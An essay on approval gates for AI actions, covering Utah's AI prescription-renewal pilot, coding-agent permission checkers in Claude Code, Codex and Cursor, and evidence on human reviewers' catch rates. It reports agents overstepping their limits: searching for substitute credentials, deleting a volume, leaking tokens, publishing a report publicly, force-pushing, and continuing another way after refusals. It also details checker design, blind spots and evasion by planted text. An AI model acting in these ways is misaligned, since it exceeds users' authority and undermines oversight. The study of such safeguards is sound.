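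The early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic's public figure of 97% counts a case as agreement if either of two doctors approved. Utah officials say in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors. However, Nonalgorithmic reports that both doctors disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals that raised safety concerns.

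These doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to learn about an abnormal blood test, the doctor might miss it too and agree with the AI. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They concluded that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state has since begun an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians.

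The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often it agrees with doctors but sets no minimum for moving to the next phase. Utah was stricter with its next pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's early results would miss the first threshold, even at 97%.

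In October, Utah also authorized an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Under the agreement for Doctronic's renewals, the state won't discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber". After Phase One, when doctors no longer review every renewal, a prescription may carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at it.

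## How coding agents sort single actions

Doctronic's pilot in Utah gets few enough renewal requests for a doctor to look at every one. A coding agent that takes one action every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day. To fix a bug that shows prices in the wrong currency, it searches the code, opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, and each step is a separate action on the developer's computer.

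Asking the developer about every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Claude Code used to come close. By default, it asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Wang and colleagues point out that one request to reorganise a program's login code could bring up dozens of prompts. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Amazon's coding agent asked permission before 15.8% of its actions during one week of command-line sessions, and that users approved 97.1% of the requests. At those rates, a day of 2,880 actions would produce 455 requests, of which the user would refuse about 13.

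Vendors therefore try to pick out the few actions that need a check, but the text of a command often doesn't show whether it is one of them. In git, the command "push" copies new code from the developer's machine to another copy of the project, usually on a server. Developers push to their company's private server several times a day. If the destination is a public website, the same command can leak customers' data, and deleting the files afterwards won't remove the copies that strangers have made. A rule based only on the command would have to stop every push or none.

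### One session through three tiers

Suppose a developer at a travel company asks Claude Code to fix a currency bug and push the fix. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers.

1. **Read-only tools and the user's own rules.** The agent searches for the word "currency" and opens the files it finds. Claude Code allows this outright because these tools can't change anything. It also allows actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker.
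2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent changes three files in the project folder. Claude Code allows this too, since git shows exactly what changed and the developer can review it later.
3. **Everything else.** Running the tests and pushing the fix are shell commands, so they go to the permission checker. So do web requests, changes to files outside the project and the launch of further agents.

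The first two tiers take little computation because they depend only on which tool the agent is using and where. They also leave more for the third tier to catch. Opening a file changes nothing, but it may give the agent a password, and then only the checker can stop the agent from sending that password over the internet. According to Anthropic, later versions also send some edits inside the project to the checker, including changes to git's own records and to the agent's settings.

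### How the checker decides

The checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding.

Both stages apply the same rules in the same order. They start with the block rules, of which there were more than twenty in March, in four groups:

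- destroying data or sending it outside the company
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as unfamiliar code or a password it happened to find
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work, for example by releasing software to customers

The exceptions come next, and they allow harmless actions that match a block rule. The agent may install software the project already lists as a requirement. It may also push to the branch it is working on, a separate line of changes that colleagues can inspect before adding it to the main version. The currency fix fits this exception. In March, a push straight to the main version matched a block rule, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* records that later releases allow it.

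The checker compares each action with what the user asked for. An action isn't authorized merely because it would help with the task, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The checker also has to assess what a command would do. If the agent writes a script that pushes the code and then runs the script, the push gets the same scrutiny as if the agent had run the push command directly.

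The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification couldn't sway the decision. It removed the results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the checker caught less overreach when both were added back. It caught the most when it received only the commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

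Suppose the push fails because the developer's credential has expired, and the agent starts searching other files for a different one, as the agent at PocketOS did. The block rules cover this search because the credential may belong to another task. The agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. It might then ask the developer to log in again.

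Most blocks never reach a person. Claude Code stops to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. In March, it ended the session if no user was available. In the current version, an unattended agent still can't take the blocked action but continues with the rest of its work.

A developer who wants human sign-off on pushes can set a rule, described in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, that makes Claude Code ask the user before running any command that begins with "git push", whatever the checker would have decided. The rule is reliable for commands in that form, but it matches the text of the command, so a push inside a script could bypass it and go to the checker instead.

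### What the March evaluation found

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked about 850 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of 8.5%. The two stages together blocked about 40, a rate of 0.4%.

The second stage can release an action that the first has flagged, but it doesn't check actions that the first let through. Adding it can therefore raise the miss rate but not lower it. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

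To compare the two arrangements, suppose that 10 of the 10,000 actions overreach and should be stopped. The first stage alone would block about nine of them, along with roughly 850 acceptable actions, so only about one block in a hundred would be justified. Both stages together would block about eight, along with 40 acceptable actions, so about one block in six would be justified. An agent can work with both stages in place, but with only the first it would keep abandoning good approaches, and its user would probably turn the checker off.

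The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The cases are real, though, and past incidents at the company included an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

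Anthropic considers the checker a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic's later study of paid testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), a set of changes that colleagues are about to review. The agent tidies the changes and then force-pushes them, which overwrites the history on the server and may destroy a colleague's work. The checker classifies the force push as destructive but accepts the clean-up request as permission for it.

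The danger of an action is mostly clear from the command, since a force push overwrites history no matter who asked for it. Consent depends on the agent's authorization scope, meaning what its instructions allow it to act on, which people rarely spell out. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

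A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it couldn't avoid them all. If the user has two jobs running with similar names, "cancel my job" could mean either one. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can resolve such cases, because only the user has the missing information. Their further argument that companies had learned this from experience is out of date. None of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on a model to judge what the user intended, but several of the largest vendors now sell a check that does. A model still can't supply the missing information, so the agent sometimes has to ask.

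Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current rules instead require more precise permission from the user. Telling the agent "you can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch, and even then the permission normally covers only one action. This should reduce misses, but users who don't know the rule will see the agent refuse things they thought they had allowed.

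Restrictions are easier to state than permissions. If the developer writes "don't push until I review", the checker blocks any push until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, and it can be lost when a long conversation fills the model's memory and Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary. A permission rule doesn't have this weakness because, as Anthropic explains, the program enforces it regardless of what the model has in memory or tries to do.

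Consent can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorized. The checker therefore examines the task before the handover, while it can still compare it with the person's original request.

### Where the code goes

In August 2026, Anthropic described two additions that affect pushing code. One is a category of "hard denies", actions that the checker never approves even if the user requests them. By default, this includes sending company data or passwords to an outside destination. The user can still leave auto mode and approve the command, or type it themselves, so the decision rests with a person.

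The other addition checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Claude Code trusts the project's own repository (its files and their history) and the server copies linked to it when the session began. The rules now treat similar commands very differently.

| What the agent tries to push | Result under the rules in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The currency fix, to the company's own repository | Allowed |
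| The same fix, to a branch called "production" | Judged separately, because the push may release the software to customers |
| The same fix, to a server the agent linked during the session | Blocked, unless the user named that server |
| The same fix, as a force push | Blocked, unless the user named the branch |
| A file of customers' details, to a public repository | Blocked |

Making the last repository private wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because under the rules privacy alone doesn't justify storing passwords or personal data there. A company's private repository may be open to hundreds of employees and contractors who have no reason to see a customer's passport number.

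One incident inside Anthropic shows why the destination matters. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. From the agent's side, this was a reasonable way to finish the task, but the checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

The extra context also seems to help against deliberate attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with artificial attacks, Anthropic mainly gave the checker more information, including whether a repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but the checker also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never saw.

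The check on destinations still has a gap. Claude Code treats a repository as private unless its address, the user's messages or the agent's commands suggest otherwise. If a colleague made the repository public last week, a command that looks up its status would show this, but the checker doesn't normally receive command results, which protects it from instructions planted in them. It can therefore miss the change that makes a push dangerous.

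### How Codex and Cursor draw the boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. By default, the agent can change files only in its workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It works freely inside these limits and needs approval to go beyond them. Pushing code requires network access, so every push needs approval, whether it goes to the company's server or to a public website.

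Approval requests go to the user unless the user or the company turns on Auto-review, which sends them to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. The reviewer can allow low- and medium-risk actions, can allow high-risk ones only with sufficient authorization from the user, and refuses critical ones. It interrupts the first agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

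*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked.

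OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks requests that users would approve, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement, since some of those users may have approved things they shouldn't have.

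OpenAI made the opposite choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer should see. Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore find out that a repository is public, but it is also more exposed to text planted by an attacker. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't examine anything the agent does inside the sandbox, where a careless agent can still destroy hours of work.

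Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, now has its own Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that its checker can open files before deciding, because a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. Before a push, such a checker could search the project and find the file of customers' details. Cursor built its tests from 6,122 labelled examples, taken from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, and added artificial cases of rarer dangers.

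Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations in this mode include at least one interruption for the user. Some corporate customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. These figures measure convenience, and without a miss rate or a false-block rate, they don't show whether the checker blocks the right actions.

All three products usually return a blocked action to the agent, which looks for another way. GitHub's Copilot is more cautious. Its checker lets clearly safe requests through and refers all others to the user (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*). Amazon's Kiro blocks what looks unsafe and asks the user about actions its checker can't clearly classify. For the ambiguous "cancel my job", asking is clearly better, because an agent that receives only a refusal may guess again. However, asking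 adds prompts, which all these products were designed to reduce.

### Context without authority

Permission tiers can distinguish a routine push from a leak because the checker examines each push just before it happens. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider classifies an admissions tool before any university has used it, so the classification can't be based on individual uses.

Because of this attention to context, a developer can't be sure of the answer in advance, unlike a company that consults the EU's list. Even the same case can get different answers. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their checker allowed six times and blocked four times, which usually meant that the rule was unclear. They could then rewrite the rule, but only for the cases they had thought to test.

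A bigger limitation is that the tiers bind only people who accept them or work for someone who does. An individual user can start Claude Code in a mode that skips almost all checks, but a company has more control over its staff. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes controls ranging from written instructions, which are only advice, to a policy managed by the company, the one layer that a user cannot remove. A developer can't override a company's outright ban on a command, but can override one of its softer block rules by adding an exception to their own settings. OpenAI describes a similar control, an administrator's file that limits which sandbox settings employees may choose.

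Nobody outside the company has any such control. The travel company's customers would suffer if an agent published their passport numbers, but they can't require a check on the agent's pushes or find out whether there is one. Unlike any setting in a coding tool, the AI Act can impose duties on an unwilling provider.

The owner of the system an agent acts on can do something similar on a smaller scale. Railway's 48-hour delay now applies to every deletion an agent sends through Railway's API, whatever the agent's settings. A code server can block changes to the main version until a colleague approves them, even if the developer who sent them has turned off every check on their own machine.

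## Whether the person who signs catches the error

Requiring human approval prevents harm from an error only if the approver notices it, whether that person is a programmer reviewing a code change, an officer reviewing a list of targets, or a doctor reviewing a recommended drug. In recent experiments, people who had to approve an AI agent's actions caught between one in seven and about three in five of the planted errors.

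### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic reported the lowest of these figures in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and had them work in an environment set up for the test. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran its permission checker on the same commands.

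| | Checker stopped it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the checker's would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, about 5%, well below their overall rate. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that commands that get past a good checker often look harmless to a person too. When a company applies the expected-loss test to a reviewer who works behind a checker, it should therefore use the reviewer's catch rate on what the checker lets through.

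The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation but perhaps not the only one, because testers who approve everything without reading also get through more prompts.

The experiment may make people look worse at catching errors than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and were less likely to recognise, say, the name of a live database. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline.

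Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made the checker the default on several plans. A reviewer who refused every command would score 100%, and the announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that either side stopped in this experiment. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar difference, though. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep approving by hand.

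In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got a much better result from people who don't work in software. In one arm of an experiment that also tested rules written by users, 34 participants approved or refused each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions during a day of emails and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants stopped 59.6% of those and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

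These results are compatible because the conditions were so different. In Yan's study, nearly two in five actions should have been refused, the prompts described consequences in plain language, and the session ended after 18 actions. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. Participants also seem to have judged actions more by their harm than by whether the user had authorized them. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

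### Single prompts and whole plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Developers see a plan once, in ordinary language, when they are already thinking about what they want. A permission prompt interrupts them during another task and shows a command whose purpose they may have to work out. If a rule's author can require only a few sign-offs, these figures are a reason to require one for the plan.

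The gap probably overstates how much better people are at catching errors in plans. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while most single commands are harmless and deserve approval. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in some of the plans and counting how many users notice it.

A plan also can't show what the agent decides later. At PocketOS, the agent might have submitted an honest plan to fix a problem in the staging environment, and Jer Crane could reasonably have approved it. The agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into the wrong credential. Destructive steps that weren't in the approved plan therefore need a second sign-off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists plan review alongside other alternatives to a plain yes or no, such as letting people modify a proposed action. One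 of its examples is Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand an action back to a person to change the details before it runs.

### Doctors, recruiters and judges

Governments relied on human reviewers well before coding agents did. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of each decision, so his argument applies directly to action approval.

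He argues that all three kinds of policy depend on abilities that people mostly don't show. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Explanations of the algorithm's output, a common remedy, have in some studies made people trust wrong answers more.

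Green also gives a reason to expect this. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

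Later experiments on doctors support him on automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and its top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Both groups received correct advice on the other three patients, so the loss on the patients with wrong advice was probably about twice the difference between these averages.

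Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. AI advice can still improve decisions overall. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

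Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

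In the experiment reported in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants followed the two systems equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic system's biased advice still had an effect, as participants who used it discriminated against women, while those who decided alone favoured them. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people like these to override a bad recommendation. The paper, by the Commission's own researchers, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

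Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports a trial in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and another study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. An average can hide a minority of reviewers who are good at the job, and an organisation could identify them by measuring its reviewers' performance.

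Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in research on oversight generally. For example, the physicians received wrong advice in half of their cases. In ordinary practice, a doctor would receive it less often and might be less alert to it.

### When practitioners look closely

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle requests from coding agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About 77% said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when the request is unexpected.

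A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said they wouldn't read anything if a deadline was three hours away. These volunteers were describing their own habits, and their accounts are hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, 86% of whom approved a dangerous command. The testers were different people with less at stake, but it also seems likely that practitioners overestimate how often they check.

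People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they deliberately paid little attention to work that didn't matter and more to work that did. This is sensible, but a user often has to read a request closely to learn that it matters. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action, which would let people see part of the stakes at a glance.

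### Is sign-off pointless?

Someone might draw a stronger conclusion from these results.

1. The purpose of sign-off is to stop harmful actions.
2. People who review an AI system's output catch few of its errors.
3. Review takes time and delays good work.
4. A safeguard that achieves little of its purpose at a real cost isn't worth having.
5. Sign-off therefore isn't worth having.

The claim that people catch few errors is true of long queues of routine prompts, but Yan's participants caught most of the overreach they saw. The claim about cost does not account for the size of the loss. By the expected-loss test, a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions can still be worth paying for if one such action would cost millions. That defence is weaker where a checker has already removed most of the danger, because only the further harm the reviewer prevents can then justify the cost.

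Catch rates also aren't fixed. Four conditions seem to affect them, and an organisation controls all four.

Removing routine requests from the queue should help reviewers with the rest, but if nearly all of those are harmless too, reviewers may still stop expecting to refuse any. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors may also restore some attention. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking.

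The person who signs needs enough time to catch an error. In 2018, a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine. Nobody can exercise judgement in that time. Sign-off at least makes the system wait for a person, but a manager who expects 400 approvals a day leaves about a minute for each.

**Information.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on evaluations by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9. The result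 is consistent with Green's finding that explanations don't help, because an explanation usually supports the recommendation, while Qazi and colleagues gave doctors an independent reason to doubt it.

**Power to refuse.** A reviewer needs to be able to stop the work as well as withhold a signature. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, a coding agent stopped asking and continued the task another way, and that it was unclear whether this complied with the refusals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access and roll back its actions. An employee also needs to know that refusing won't damage their career, which no software setting can guarantee.

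Sign-off may also prevent errors before they reach the reviewer. A developer who must ask a named colleague to approve a release has a reason to check it first. The experiments couldn't detect this effect because they counted only the errors shown to a reviewer. The effect is plausible when a person makes the request, but less so when an agent does, because a blocked agent usually looks for another way to proceed.

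### Responsibility and blame

Sign-off is meant to stop harmful actions, but it also settles who must answer for them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can attribute to one identifiable party, because designers, data, training and users all contributed. California's rule on health insurance narrows that gap by requiring a denial to include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. A doctor can call that person and demand reasons, which is useful even if the professional missed the error the first time.

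Critics reply that a signature may move the blame to whoever is nearest. The researcher Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong medicine. People blame the nurse whose job was to check the answer, not those who supplied the chatbot.

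Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen to buy a system with that record.

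Experiments suggest this habit is common. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) finds that when a person and an AI system share responsibility for a moral failure, people assign more of it to the person, even when they are that person. A company that requires someone to sign off can therefore expect the signer to take much of the blame, even if they couldn't have prevented the harm.

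This reply is right about many existing arrangements, but it doesn't show that sign-off can never assign responsibility fairly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, under which responsibility must lead back to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who neither understands the system nor can influence it fails this condition, even if the manager signs every form. By the same standard, it is fair to hold a nurse responsible for approving an obvious overdose if the nurse had five minutes and the patient's record. If the hospital gave the nurse 300 recommendations to approve in a shift, whoever set that number should be held responsible for the errors the nurse missed.

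Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that its reviewers can do the task it plans to give them, and then get approval after public review. This amounts to a system approval that covers the human reviewers as well as the software. An agency could still write a flattering report, and the public body that reads it could approve it without much scrutiny. A test with planted errors would make that harder, because few agencies would want to present human review as a safeguard after publishing that their reviewers caught only 5% of the errors.

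## Who has the power to draw the line

Green's proposal gives a public body the final decision, but the agency that wants the algorithm writes the report. If the body has three staff and receives forty long reports a year, it will probably approve most of them with few changes, so it may have little influence over the decisions it has the right to make.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave this problem its standard terms in a 1997 paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. A chief executive may have the right to choose the company's accounting software, but if only the finance manager has compared the products, the chief executive will usually follow the manager's recommendation.

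In a simple version of their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which option is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then chooses. If the superior learns nothing but the subordinate has succeeded, which happens with probability *e*, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E)·e

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider may decide for itself that its product qualifies for an exception to the high-risk class. Suppose that providers always know their own products (*e* = 1) and that a national authority examines 5% of these claims closely enough to form its own view. The authority has the right to overrule any of them, but in practice the providers decide 95%.

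The superior in the model accepts proposals without reading them because the two sides' interests overlap enough that accepting is better than refusing. A regulator that trusted providers less could reject every exception until the provider proved its case. It would have more control, but honest providers would wait longer for approval.

Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. A developer who has to answer 400 permission prompts in a day faces both. The developer can refuse any request, but will mostly approve what the agent proposes.

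Six parties could plausibly decide what needs sign-off, and each has reasons to prefer a looser or a tighter boundary.

| | Gains from a looser boundary | Gains from a tighter boundary | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislators** | Support from industry, cheaper services | Less blame after a scandal | Courts, voters, later legislatures |
| **Regulators** | Fewer products to examine | Less blame after an accident | Courts and legislators |
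| **The maker** | Lower costs, earlier sales | Fewer lawsuits, a reputation for safety | Regulators; customers can go elsewhere |
| **The organisation using the system** | Less staff time | Fewer accidents that it has to pay for | Regulators, courts, limits built into the product |
| **The individual user** | Fewer interruptions | Protection for their own files and money | Their employer, limits built into the product |
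| **An AI model** | None of its own, but training may reward finished tasks | None of its own, but training may reward caution | The user, the employer, the vendor |

### Legislators and regulators

Legislators know what the public worries about, but they usually know little about how a particular product works, and they need years to change a law. Their decisions are also the hardest to undo. If Congress wrote the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, a defence secretary could no longer remove it by issuing a new directive.

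Regulators see products from many companies and can compare their accidents, which no single maker can do, but they depend heavily on what the makers submit. They are also blamed more for approving a harmful device than for delaying a useful one, because the families of people killed by a device know whom to accuse, while nobody can identify the people a delayed device would have saved. This pushes regulators to oversee more products, while a shortage of staff pushes them to oversee fewer.

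Legislators can overrule regulators, whether to tighten or loosen the rules. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the FDA's authority, and in the EU either Parliament or the Council can stop the Commission from adding a use to the high-risk list.

### The argument for letting makers classify their own products

Much of the AI Act relies on self-classification. The case for it runs as follows.

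1. The maker knows its system better than anyone else does.
2. Regulators can't examine every system before it goes on sale.
3. Penalties after the event deter makers from choosing the wrong class on purpose.
4. The maker should therefore classify its own system, and the regulator should check afterwards.

The maker of an AI system knows its code and test results best, but it knows less about how customers will use the product. The vendor of an admissions tool, for example, may not know which universities admit or reject applicants on the score alone. Because the maker knows its system best, it is also best able to leave awkward facts out of its documentation.

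The second premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the maker should decide alone. A regulator could examine only the claims that take a product out of the strict class, and there are far fewer of those than there are products. Independent bodies could also do this work, as they do for many medical devices in the EU, but they have a reason to be lenient because the makers pay them.

The third premise depends on how often regulators catch offenders. If a false claim saves a company *S*, the authority detects it with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*, the fine removes the profit only if

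q·F > S

Suppose a company saves €400,000 by staying out of the high-risk class, and the authority catches one false claim in fifty. The fine would have to exceed €20 million to deter false claims. Fines also do little to prevent honest mistakes, and they are imposed only after the harm is done.

The argument works best where people notice mistakes quickly. If a lift's door sensor fails, passengers notice. If an admissions score is unfair to some applicants, they may never learn that a score existed, so they can't complain and *q* stays low. The EU does nearly the opposite of what this suggests, since the lift sensor may need an outside assessor while the admissions vendor assesses itself. Inspectors have decades of experience with lifts and very little with admissions software, and a faulty lift can kill someone. But as a result, self-classification covers many of the products whose errors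 are hardest to see.

### Agencies that classify their own uses

The organisation that uses a system knows how much its staff rely on the output, while the maker can only guess. It also pays for their time, so it has an incentive to limit human review. US federal agencies are in this position when they classify their own uses of AI under M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025.

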